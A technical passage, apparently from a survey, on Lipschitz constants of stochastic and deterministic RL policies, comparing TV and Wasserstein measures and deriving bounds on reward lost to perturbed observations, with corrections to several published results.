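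Pedley and colleagues fix σ at 0.1 for every torque, so c is about 4. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, they allow an error of up to 0.075 in each of its 11 normalised readings, or a Euclidean error of up to 0.075 × √11 ≈ 0.25. Even if K were 1, the linear bound on the per-step deviation would be 4 × 0.25, or about 1, and the exact formula would give 0.79. With a Gaussian this narrow, TV bounds are nearly vacuous at error sizes that are ordinary in robot experiments.

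Robot controllers often limit the range of an action after drawing it. Passing the action through an invertible squashing function leaves TV unchanged, because each event before the squashing corresponds to one after it. Clipping the action at a maximum can reduce TV but can't increase it. In both cases c remains an upper bound.

Some networks output σ as well as the mean, so that the amount of randomness varies with the observation. The bound then needs a second term. For two Gaussians with the same mean, TV is at most 0.484 times the difference between the logarithms of their standard deviations. By the triangle inequality,

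L ≤ K_mean/(σ_min·√(2π)) + 0.484 · K_log σ,

where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation that the network can output, and the two K's are the network constants of the mean and of log σ. The first term becomes very large if the network can make σ very small at even one observation.

### More randomness, a smaller constant

Since c is proportional to 1/σ, adding noise to the actions lowers L without changing the network. For example, if a steering policy has mean action 2o, then K = 2, and an observation error of 0.05 shifts the mean action by 0.1.

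| σ | L | Shift in the mean action | TV change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.98 | 0.1 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.040 |

Increasing σ from 0.1 to 1 divides the policy's constant by ten. The same observation error still moves the mean action by 0.1 in every row, but TV falls because the steering now varies so much at random that a shift of 0.1 is hard to detect. The lower constant does not make this a better driving policy, since the added randomness also makes the steering erratic.

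Temperature has the same effect on softmax policies. Raising T makes L as small as we like, and in the limit the policy chooses uniformly at random and has L = 0. Temperature does not change the ranking of the logits, so the preferred action still switches from left to right at the same observations. If a designer trains a stochastic policy but then always takes the mean action or the action with the highest logit, the stochastic policy's constant does not apply to the resulting deterministic policy. To compare two policies by their constants, we therefore need to know σ or T as well as L, and K is worth reporting separately.

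A theorem by Wu and colleagues for Gaussian policies wrongly gives a constant that increases with σ. Their constant is proportional to the magnitude of the covariance matrix, so doubling σ quadruples it, while the true constant halves. The formula for the KL divergence between the two Gaussians contains the inverse of the covariance matrix, but one step of the proof replaces the inverse with the matrix itself. Wu and colleagues include the Gaussian case only for completeness and do not use it in their experiments.

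### Bounding the network constant

A typical network alternates linear layers with a simple function applied to each number separately, most commonly ReLU, relu(x) = max(x, 0). ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed bias vector, which doesn't affect the difference between two outputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of W. In the max norm, this is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm.

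When functions act one after another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of their constants. The product of the layer norms is thus an upper bound on K, and it takes almost no time to compute. A small example shows where it loses accuracy. Let a policy have two readings, o₁ and o₂, and two hidden units,

h₁ = relu(o₁ + o₂) and h₂ = relu(o₁ − o₂),

with logits 2h₁ − h₂ for "left" and 2h₂ − h₁ for "right". If each reading can change by ε, each hidden unit can change by at most 2ε, so the norm of the first layer is 2. The absolute weights in each row of the second layer add up to 3. The product bound is K ≤ 6.

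The true value is K = 4. To move the "left" logit by 6ε, an adversary would have to raise h₁ by 2ε and lower h₂ by 2ε at the same time. Raising h₁ by that much requires both readings to rise, which leaves h₂ unchanged. The product bound combines each layer's worst case, although no single perturbation produces both.

With c = 1/2, the product bound gives L ≤ 3, and the true K gives L ≤ 2. The difference between the two logits is 3h₁ − 3h₂, which changes by at most 6ε, so the spread rule gives L ≤ 6/4 = 1.5. This bound is exact because, near the observation (1, 0), both hidden units are positive and the difference between the logits is 6o₂, so the probability of "left" is σ(6o₂), which has slope 1.5 at o₂ = 0. The product bound, which is the simplest to calculate, is twice the exact constant even for this network of eight weights.

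The errors multiply with depth. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) reports that earlier papers found the product bound too large by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. It also gives an example in which the ratio of the bound to the true constant is infinite. If y = relu(1000x) and z = relu(−1000y), the product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

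### Tighter upper bounds

A network made of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active and inactive hidden units has its own linear function, and K is the largest norm of these functions over the patterns that occur. A network with N hidden units can have up to 2ᴺ patterns. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) notes that computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Exact methods exist for small networks, but their running time can grow exponentially.

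The best-known compromise is a semidefinite program called LipSDP. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, describes it in detail for networks whose activation functions have slopes within a known range. For ReLU, the slope is between 0 and 1, so when a unit's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more. This gives one quadratic inequality for every hidden unit. LipSDP looks for nonnegative weights such that the weighted sum of these inequalities proves that the squared change in the output is at most t times the squared change in the input. It chooses the weights that make t as small as possible, and √t is then an upper bound on K in the Euclidean norm.

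Kuang and colleagues illustrate the gain with the function relu(μx) − relu(λx), where μ > λ > 0. Take μ = 3 and λ = 2. If we know only that each ReLU has a slope between −1 and 1, the two terms could reinforce each other, and the best possible bound is 3 + 2 = 5. If we know that the slopes are between 0 and 1, the terms can't reinforce each other, and the bound falls to 3. The true constant is 1, because both units are active for the same values of x and their slopes always subtract.

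The semidefinite program misses this last step because it doesn't use the biases, which determine where each unit switches on. The functions relu(x) − relu(x) and relu(x) − relu(x − 1) have the same weights and differ in one bias. The first is always 0, while the second rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Any method that uses only the weights must therefore give both a bound of at least 1.

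Rescaling a network's weights can give part of the gain from semidefinite programming in less time. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the product of the layer norms. Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling that makes this product smallest. On a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the plain product was 26.78, the rescaled product 21.94 and the semidefinite bound 17.88. The rescaling took 31 seconds and the semidefinite method nearly five minutes. The plain product is about 1.5 times the semidefinite bound in this network, far below the factors of 10²⁰ that appear elsewhere.

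Other methods bound the network only near a given observation, which suits the local constant. Interval propagation starts with the range of each reading and computes the range of every hidden unit in turn. In the two-reading example, suppose the true observation is (1, 0) and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. The input to each hidden unit is then between 0.8 and 1.2, so both units are active throughout that region. The network is therefore linear there, and finding its local constant is simple arithmetic.

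If a unit's range includes zero, we do not know whether it is active. Linear relaxation then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the later layers. Unlike plain intervals, the lines preserve how each unit depends on the readings, so opposing effects can still cancel. Both techniques work well in small regions. As the region grows, more units become uncertain and the ranges widen from layer to layer. Kuang and colleagues point out that the bounds then become uninformative.

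Xu and Sivaranjani combine the two approaches. Their method computes the range of each unit near a chosen input, uses it to narrow the possible slopes, and then solves a small semidefinite problem for each layer. The computation grows linearly with depth, whereas the original LipSDP solves one large problem for the whole network. On a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the region shrank, the new upper bounds fell almost to that slope.

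The improvement is smaller but still useful on a trained network. For a digit classifier trained to have small slopes, the product bound was 236.4. Either type of bound gives a distance within which an image can change without changing the classifier's answer, and the average distance was 6.14 times larger with the local bounds than with the product bound. A policy's designer could use the same calculation to find a limit on observation error below which the preferred action cannot switch.

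### Lower bounds by searching

To tell how loose an upper bound is, we also need a lower bound. As with L, any pair of observations provides one, namely the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. The usual method starts from an observation o and adjusts a small perturbation v by gradient ascent to maximize this ratio. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, did this for policies that play the Atari game Pong from screen images. For an ordinary network with no limit on its constant, they found a ratio of 738.

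They also tested networks built to guarantee a chosen upper bound. The table gives the results for a guaranteed bound of 10, averaged over four training runs, and for the random network from Xu and Sivaranjani. All values use the Euclidean norm.

| Network | Lower bound on K | Upper bound on K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 layers | 0.0015 | 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Pong, spectral normalisation | 2.78 | 10 | 3.6 |
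| Pong, Sandwich layers | 6.90 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Pong, Cayley layers | 8.99 | 10 | 1.1 |

The lower bound for the random network comes from a single point, and the network's global constant could lie anywhere in the enormous range between the lower and upper bounds. For the Pong policies with Cayley layers, K is known to within about 11 per cent. Spectral normalisation and Cayley layers both rely on the product of layer norms for their guarantee, so the formula alone does not make the bound loose. All singular values of a Cayley layer's weight matrix equal 1, so the linear part of the layer preserves the length of any change in the input. In a spectrally normalised layer, only the largest singular value is 1, and changes in other directions may shrink. The product bound is loose mainly in networks whose layers do not all amplify the same directions.

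A gap may also mean that the search missed larger ratios. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and it starts from a limited set of observations. If it finds a ratio of 2.78, K is at least 2.78 but could still be 3 or 9.

A lower bound on K does not give a lower bound on L. The perturbation that moves the logits furthest might shift them all by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output, or might occur where the policy is already almost certain of its action. To find a lower bound on L, we have to compare the action distributions. One of the attacks that Pedley and colleagues use comes close, since it looks for the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between the two distributions. Dividing the resulting TV distance by the size of the perturbation gives a lower bound on L.

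### Pruning, and the difference between a bound and the constant

Mistaking an upper bound for the constant can lead to false conclusions, for example about pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley and colleagues prove that pruning can never increase a certain upper bound on the reward that a policy loses to perturbed observations. The bound is proportional to c, to ε and to a product over the layers. Each layer's factor is either its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or the square root of the product of its largest absolute row sum and its largest absolute column sum, whichever is smaller. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either quantity, so it cannot increase the bound.

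The theorem is correct as a statement about this bound, apart from the softmax factor. The stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that pruning "never makes the policy less robust", does not follow. The earlier function relu(x) − relu(x) is a counterexample. Its two hidden units cancel exactly, so its output is always 0 and its constant is 0. Each layer has norm √2 under both of Pedley and colleagues' measures, so their bound is √2 × √2 = 2. Pruning one branch by setting its two weights to zero leaves relu(x), which lowers the bound from 2 to 1 but raises the true constant from 0 to 1.

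If the function is the mean of a Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1, pruning raises the policy's constant L from 0 to about 4. The original policy ignores its observation, so observation noise cannot affect it, but after pruning, an observation error of 0.1 at a positive x changes the action distribution by 0.38 in TV.

Exact cancellation is an extreme case, but the same reversal can occur in a single linear layer with no hidden units. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero raises the spectral norm to 1.62, because the rows are no longer perpendicular. The Frobenius norm falls from 2 to 1.73, and Pedley and colleagues' bound for the layer also falls. The spectral norm would have given the theorem a tighter bound, but pruning can increase it, so the proof requires the looser measures.

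That choice loosens the bound more as the network gets wider. Pedley and colleagues use hidden layers of 256 units and start training from orthogonal weight matrices. Apart from an overall scale factor, a 256 by 256 orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 16. The row-and-column measure is about 14 for a typical random orthogonal matrix. At the start of training, the bound for such a layer is therefore roughly 14 times its true constant, and pruning may lower the bound mostly by removing this excess.

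Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and they offer a local alternative. It limits the TV change at a given observation to

c · (‖J‖·ε + ½β·ε²),

where ‖J‖ is the norm of the network's matrix of partial derivatives at that observation and β limits how quickly those derivatives can change. For small ε this follows the network's actual slope, so it can rise when pruning makes the network more sensitive, as they note themselves. It also requires a finite β. A network with smooth activation functions such as tanh has one, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on, and there the formula applies only if no unit switches within the distance ε.

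## Deterministic policies and the Wasserstein alternative

Many controllers use a deterministic policy, which puts all the probability on a single action, π(o), at each observation o. If another observation leads to a different action, the event "the action is π(o)" has probability 1 at o and 0 at the other observation. The TV distance between the two action distributions is therefore 1, however close the actions are.

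### Why the constant becomes infinite

On a connected set of observations, such as an interval or a box, L is 0 for a constant deterministic policy and infinite for every other deterministic policy. The TV distance between the action distributions of a deterministic policy at two observations is 0 if the actions are the same and 1 if they differ. If L were finite, any two observations closer than 1/L would give a TV distance below 1, so their actions would be the same. Steps shorter than 1/L lead from any observation in the set to any other, so the policy would be constant.

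Digital images are an exception, because their pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so two different images differ by at least 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Every non-constant deterministic policy on such images has L = 255. This finite value is no more useful than an infinite one, since L·ε is already 1 for the smallest possible perturbation.

With continuous actions, the problem comes from the TV distance itself, which is 1 between any two different deterministic actions, however close they are. For example, if the steering policy with mean action 2o has its noise removed, moving o from 5 to 5.05 changes the angle only from 10.0° to 10.1°, but the TV distance is 1. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) describes the same problem for a robot that learns by copying an expert. If both are deterministic and the copy is off by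 a tiny amount in every state, the mean squared error is tiny but the TV distance is 1 in every state, so a guarantee based on TV is useless.

When a policy chooses greedily among discrete actions, its behavior really does jump. For example, the logistic policy that pushes left with probability σ(ko) has a Lipschitz constant of k/4, which is 2 for k = 8, 20 for k = 80 and 200 for k = 800. As k goes to infinity, the policy always pushes left when o is positive and right when o is negative, so an arbitrarily small error near o = 0 can reverse the push. Replacing TV with another distance doesn't remove the jump, because any distance that separates left from right will jump too.

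For greedy policies, a more useful measure is how far the observation can move before the chosen action changes. *Lipschitz MDPs* (2023), a set of course notes, derives such a radius. Suppose the value of each action changes by at most L_Q per unit of change in the state, and the best action leads the second best by Δ. The lead can shrink by at most 2·L_Q per unit, so the best action stays the same within a distance of Δ/(2·L_Q). With Δ = 0.4 and L_Q = 2, the radius is 0.1. The same argument works if a network's scores replace the true values. Zhang and colleagues train greedy policies with a penalty that applies when a permitted perturbation can bring another action's score close to or above that of the preferred action.

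### Adding noise to the action

For continuous actions, one repair is to make the policy slightly random. Zhang and colleagues use it for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that trains deterministic controllers. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component of the action, so that the distributions at nearby observations overlap. Their Theorem 6 gives the distance between the noisy policies as

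TV = √(2/π) · d/σ + O(d³),

where d is the Euclidean distance between the two actions before the noise. The last term is negligible when d is small.

The coefficient √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 is twice the 0.399 that the exact formula for Gaussian policies gives under the half-L1 definition, because the proof integrates the absolute difference between the densities without halving it. Zhang and colleagues do halve the sum in their bound on lost value, so combining the two results gives a bound that is valid but twice as large as necessary.

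Other published results confirm the smaller coefficient. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, the exact formula gives 0.383, while the leading term of Theorem 6 gives 0.798. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes an upper bound of half the distance between the means, which here is 0.5. The error is harmless in training because the penalty is the largest change in the action times a weight that the designer tunes anyway. But it matters to anyone who uses the theorem to calculate a certificate.

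L grows as the noise shrinks, so this repair needs a controller that can tolerate some noise. Maran and colleagues trained controllers with three standard algorithms on three simulated tasks (swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs), then added Gaussian noise to the controllers' actions. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance did not drop significantly even when the noise was nearly as large as the largest action allowed in either direction. They suggest that the errors do not build up because the noise has mean zero and is independent from step to step. A task with less room for error, such as steering through a narrow gap, may tolerate much less noise.

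### The Wasserstein distance

The other repair is to keep the policy deterministic and change the distance. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest expected distance between two actions that a coupling of the distributions can achieve:

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings of E[d(a, a′)].

TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings of the two action distributions, that the coupled actions differ, and W1 is the smallest expected distance between them. If any two different actions are at distance 1, the expected distance is the probability that they differ, so W1 equals TV, as *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. When each distribution puts all its probability on one action, only one coupling exists, and W1 is the distance between the two actions.

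| Two distributions of the steering angle | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10.0° and always 10.1° | 1 | 0.1° |
| Always 10° and always 50° | 1 | 40° |
| Probability 0.1 moves from straight ahead to 1° left | 0.1 | 0.1° |
| Probability 0.1 moves from straight ahead to 40° left | 0.1 | 4° |
| Gaussians with σ = 1°, means 0.1° apart | 0.040 | 0.1° |
| Gaussians with σ = 0.01°, means 0.1° apart | 1.000 | 0.1° |

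As the last two rows show, W1 between Gaussians with the same covariance is the distance between their means, however much noise there is. Adding noise therefore lowers a policy's TV constant but not its W1 constant. (*Lipschitz MDPs* also gives a formula for unequal covariances, but it is for a related distance, W2, which is only an upper bound on W1.)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) makes a similar comparison for predictions of the next state. In its example, the environment randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁, while a learned model uses a slightly different number c₂. The KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions is infinite, and the TV distance is 1 if the two do not overlap. Only W1, which equals |c₁ − c₂|, reflects how good the model is.

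W1 can also be defined as the largest difference between the expected values of f(a) under P and Q, over all functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. TV is the same maximum over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Bounding lost reward in terms of W1 therefore requires the values of actions to change gradually with the action, while a bound in terms of TV requires only that those values lie in a known range.

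### W1-Lipschitz policies

A policy is W1-Lipschitz with constant L_W if

W1(π(·|o), π(·|o′)) ≤ L_W · d(o, o′)

for every pair of observations. For a deterministic policy, the left side is the distance between the actions π(o) and π(o′), so L_W is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the function from observations to actions. If a network outputs the action directly, L_W equals the network constant K, with no conversion factor. The steering policy has L_W = 2.

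L_W depends on the units of both the action and the observation, and on the norm used to measure actions with several components. Wu and colleagues bound the largest change in any one component, then multiply by the number of components, m, to bound the Euclidean change. Multiplying by √m is enough, which lowers the factor from 17 to about 4.1 for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with 17 torques.

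With finitely many actions, L and L_W are within constant factors of each other, because W1 is at least TV times the smallest distance between two different actions and at most TV times the largest. A greedy policy that switches actions on a connected set of observations therefore has an infinite L_W as well as an infinite L. With continuous actions, two different actions can be arbitrarily close, so the lower bound no longer applies and L_W can be finite when L is infinite.

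### Smooth environments

To turn a limit on the action change into a limit on lost reward, we need to know how sharply the reward and the next state respond to the action. The standard assumption is a Lipschitz MDP, which Maran and colleagues take from Rachelson and Lagoudakis. For any two pairs of a state and an action,

|r(s, a) − r(s′, a′)| ≤ L_r · (d(s, s′) + d(a, a′)),

W1(p(·|s, a), p(·|s′, a′)) ≤ L_p · (d(s, s′) + d(a, a′)),

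where r is the reward and p is the distribution of the next state.

Even in a Lipschitz MDP, the value of an action may not be Lipschitz. A small difference in state leads to a difference in action up to L_W times as large, and together these can multiply the gap by L_p(1 + L_W) at each step. The discount factor shrinks the effect by γ per step. If γL_p(1 + L_W) < 1, the effects add up to a finite total, and the value of an action is Lipschitz with constant

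L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L_W)).

Maran and colleagues call this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, it requires L_W to be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely respond to what it observes. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the condition.

A one-action example by Maran and colleagues shows that the value function can fail to be Lipschitz. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward equals the state. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15 and clips the result to stay between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.75, the value function has a slope of 7.27 at zero, which matches the formula. With γ = 0.9, the slope at zero is infinite, because the gap between two nearby starting states grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect on the value. The policy cannot be the cause, because a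 policy with only one action has L_W = 0.

Maran and colleagues also prove that, without the condition, no finite multiple of W1 bounds the loss in every Lipschitz MDP. When the states and actions lie in bounded ranges, a weaker bound holds, proportional to W1 raised to a power below 1. In the example with γ = 0.9, their formula allows powers up to about 0.75. A power this close to 1 weakens the bound only a little, but the largest allowed power falls towards zero as the policy or the dynamics become more sensitive, and the bound then hardly improves when the action change gets smaller.

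### A certificate for deterministic policies

Wu and colleagues avoid the condition by measuring the smoothness of the dynamics in TV. Let L_P be the constant in the second inequality above when TV replaces W1, and let the rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Their certificate limits the value gap of a deterministic policy to

(L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) · L_W · ε.

A perturbation can move the action by at most L_W·ε at each step. This changes the immediate reward by at most L_r times that distance, and the distribution of the next state by at most L_P times that distance in TV. The value of the next state lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so the loss of discounted future reward is at most γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ) times the distance. Summing the losses over all steps gives the remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound.

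For the steering policy, suppose the action changes by up to 0.1, with γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and L_r = 1. If L_P = 0.01, the certificate limits the loss to 19.9. If L_P = 1, the limit is 1,000, which is vacuous because the largest possible value is 100.

The certificate requires reward and dynamics to be smooth in the action, whereas the corresponding certificate for stochastic policies does not. Rewards often jump, as when a car passes close to a post and a tenth of a degree of steering may determine whether it hits. Bukharin and colleagues mention a simulated spacecraft that receives a lump-sum reward on landing or crashing. They argue that smoothness is still a sensible guide for training because such jumps affect very few states. But a worst-case certificate has to cover those states too, and a single jump makes L_r infinite.

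### Deterministic simulators

Defining smooth dynamics by TV brings back the problem that W1 was meant to solve. In a deterministic simulator, the next-state distribution puts all its probability on a single point. If a slightly different action leads to a slightly different next state, the TV distance between the two next-state distributions is 1, and L_P is infinite for the same reason that L is for a deterministic policy.

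This affects Wu and colleagues' own experiments, which tested deterministic policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that always produces the same next state from the same state and action. Their certificate gives no finite bound there, so the measured rewards are evidence about the training method but do not test the certificate. Bukharin and colleagues name MuJoCo and Pendulum as natural examples of smooth environments, but they define smoothness with the L1 distance, and neither is smooth by that definition. Chen and colleagues, who combine a W1-Lipschitz policy with L1-smooth dynamics, acknowledge that continuous control tasks often violate the assumption about the dynamics.

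Measuring the dynamics in W1 solves this problem, because a deterministic simulator then only needs its next state to change gradually, but it also brings back the condition γL_p(1 + L_W) < 1. Real machines have some randomness, which makes L_P finite but often very large. For example, if the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 and its mean moves by 1 per unit of action, L_P is about 40.

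Another option is to add noise to the actions. Maran and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most a constant times W1 in any environment with bounded values, even if its rewards and dynamics are discontinuous. The noise averages the value over nearby actions, which smooths out jumps. Their theorem compares a noisy expert with a noisy imitator, and it also applies when the imitator is the expert's own policy acting on perturbed observations. For Gaussian noise, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 10,000·L_W·ε/σ. This is informative only if the perturbation moves the action by less than a hundredth of σ. The bound also limits the loss only relative to the noisy policy, which may already earn less than the deterministic one.

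### Choosing between TV and W1

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among a few unrelated actions, such as buttons | TV | The distance between two buttons has no natural meaning |
| Random continuous actions, with rewards or dynamics that may jump | TV | A bound on lost reward needs only bounded rewards |
| Deterministic continuous actions, with reward and dynamics smooth in the action | W1 | TV is 1 for any change in the action |
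| Deterministic continuous actions in a deterministic simulator | W1 to describe the policy; action noise for a certificate | Wu and colleagues' certificate has an infinite factor |
| Comparing policies that have different amounts of action noise | W1 | More noise lowers the TV constant even if the mean action is just as sensitive |
| Greedy choice among discrete actions | Neither | Both constants are infinite, so the distance to the nearest switch is more useful |

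## From the constant to a bound on lost reward

A policy's Lipschitz constant L limits how far a perturbation can move the action distribution at a single step. Lost reward builds up over many steps, because one wrong action can lead to a worse state and lower every later reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the per-step deviation is δ, which is at most Lε, the usual bound on the value gap is

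R_max·δ/(1 − γ)².

If L = 2, ε = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, then δ = 0.01 and the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The usual bound on lost reward is also 100, so it doesn't exclude any possible loss. A more careful argument gives a bound of about 50, which is the lowest possible using only γ, δ and R_max.

### The performance difference lemma

Let π′ be the policy that results from acting on perturbed observations, so that π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)). Imagine an agent that receives true observations for the first k steps and perturbed ones from then on. With k = 0 its value is V′, the value under perturbation, and as k grows its value approaches V, the value with true observations. Raising k by one replaces a single draw from π′ with a draw from π, at step k. The value changes by

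γᵏ · E[Σₐ (π(a|sₖ) − π′(a|sₖ)) · Q′(sₖ, a)].

Here sₖ is the state after k steps with true observations, and Q′(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting on perturbed observations from then on. Adding up these changes over all k gives

V − V′ = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · Q′(s, a)],

where s now comes from the occupancy distribution of π. This is the performance difference lemma, which researchers credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It is an exact identity, and it also holds with the roles exchanged, so that the states come from perturbed runs and the action values assume true observations.

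*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) uses the lemma to limit the harm that a training update can do to a policy. The penalty in its bound is proportional to δ², which is much smaller than δ when δ is small. The penalty has no term proportional to δ because the method calculates the update's first-order effect separately and chooses updates that make it favourable. An adversary chooses the perturbation to make that effect as unfavourable as possible, so the worst-case loss from perturbed observations is proportional to δ when δ is small.

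### The usual bound

As in the three-action example, a change in the action distribution can alter the expected value by at most the range of the action values times the TV distance. At any state, therefore,

Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · Q′(s, a) ≤ (max Q′ − min Q′) · TV.

With rewards between 0 and R_max, every Q′ lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so the sum is at most R_max·δ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the lemma's factor of 1/(1 − γ) gives a bound of R_max·δ/(1 − γ)². In the example, a changed action can reduce the return by at most 100 and the probability of a change is 0.01, so the expected loss per step is at most 1. The discount weights sum to 100, so the total loss is at most 100.

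Wu and colleagues derive this bound slightly differently. One step of their proof equates the full L1 sum with TV, so the proof, taken literally, supports only a bound of 200 in the example. Because Q′ is never negative, using its range recovers the missing factor of two. If rewards could lie anywhere between −R_max and R_max, the range of Q′ would double, and so would the bound.

Their theorem also states the bound with the local constant at a single state. This can make the bound too small, because a policy that is insensitive at that state may be very sensitive at another. The last step of their proof replaces an average over states with a maximum, so the bound should use the largest local constant among the states that the policy visits.

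Keeping the average gives a tighter bound of R_max/(1 − γ)² times the mean TV change over the occupancy distribution of π. Suppose a perturbation can move the action distribution by 0.01 during a tenth of the discounted time and not at all otherwise. The mean change is then 0.001, and the bound falls from 100 to 10. This bound weights the states by the policy's visits under true observations, so runs without an adversary are enough to estimate the weights.

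### The coupling bound

The usual bound counts some losses more than once. In the example, it allows for an average of one changed action per 100 steps and counts all future reward as lost each time. But if one wrong action has already ended all reward, a later one can't reduce it further.

To avoid the double counting, we compare two runs from the same starting state, one with true observations and one with perturbed observations. As long as the runs are in the same state, their action distributions are within δ of each other in TV. By the coupling argument, we can draw the two actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most δ. If the actions agree, we give both runs the same reward and next state. Schulman and colleagues use this coupling in one of their proofs, and *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses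 it to relate the difference in reward between two policies to the distance between their action distributions.

The probability that all actions from step 0 to step t agree is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ⁺¹. If they do, the rewards at step t are equal, and otherwise they differ by at most R_max. Therefore

V − V′ ≤ R_max · Σₜ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ⁺¹) = R_max·δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)).

In the example this is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.0199) = 50.3. The formula differs from the usual bound only by the extra term γδ in the denominator. That term keeps the bound from exceeding R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, because δ ≤ 1 − γ + γδ whenever δ ≤ 1.

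The argument holds even if the adversary varies the perturbation from step to step and bases it on everything that has happened so far, provided that it chooses the perturbation before the policy draws its action. Bukharin and colleagues also allow a different perturbation at every step, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always perturbs a given state in the same way, as do Wu and colleagues.

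### A process that attains the bound

A machine has two states, running and stopped. While it is running, the right action earns a reward of 1 and keeps it running. The wrong action earns nothing and stops it for good, after which every reward is 0. The true observation of the running machine is o = 0, and the policy takes the wrong action with probability 2|o|, capped at 1, so L = 2.

With true observations the policy never errs, and its value is 100. If the adversary shifts the observation by 0.005, the probability of the wrong action is 0.01 at every step. The value is then

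0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.7,

and the loss is 50.3, exactly as the coupling bound allows. The same construction attains the bound for every γ and δ, so improving on it requires more information about the policy or the environment.

The three-state example by Zhang and colleagues also attains the bound at δ = 1. With γ = 0.99, perturbing the observations lowers the value of the best policy for true observations from 100 to 0. The policy that acts at random has δ = 0, and its value stays at 50.

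In the machine example, the policy's probability of error is 0 at the true observation and rises from there at the maximum rate, which is impossible for a softmax policy. The logistic policy, which chooses the right action with probability σ(8o), also has L = 2, but it is that sensitive only where it errs half the time, and its total reward there is about 1. Wherever the running machine's true observation lies, an observation error of 0.005 lowers the logistic policy's value by at most about 1. The loss is largest where the policy already errs about 1 per cent of the time, and its value there falls from about 50 to 49. For a softmax policy, the global constant can overstate the loss by a factor of 50, even in an environment where every mistake is fatal.

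### The same correction for errors in the dynamics

A closely related problem is to evaluate a policy in a simulator whose dynamics are slightly wrong. The standard result is the simulation lemma. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let e_T be the largest L1 error in the distribution of the next state, and let e_R be the largest error in the expected reward. The lemma limits the error in the policy's value to

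e_R/(1 − γ) + γ·e_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_T/2))

and prove that this is the best possible bound. Their proof compares only the state-to-state transition probabilities and expected rewards that result once the policy is fixed, so it applies to perturbed observations too. A perturbation changes the next-state distribution by at most 2δ in L1 and the expected reward by at most δ. If we set e_T = 2δ and e_R = δ, the original lemma becomes the usual bound on the value gap, and the improved version becomes the coupling bound.

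According to Lobel and Parr, the original lemma is loose because its bound on the L1 distance between the two state distributions grows by e_T at every step, although an L1 distance can never exceed 2. In the example, e_T = 0.02, so the bound reaches 6 after 300 steps. They instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share. At least a fraction 1 − e_T/2 of the overlap remains after each step, so after 300 steps it is at least 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and the L1 distance is at most 1.9.

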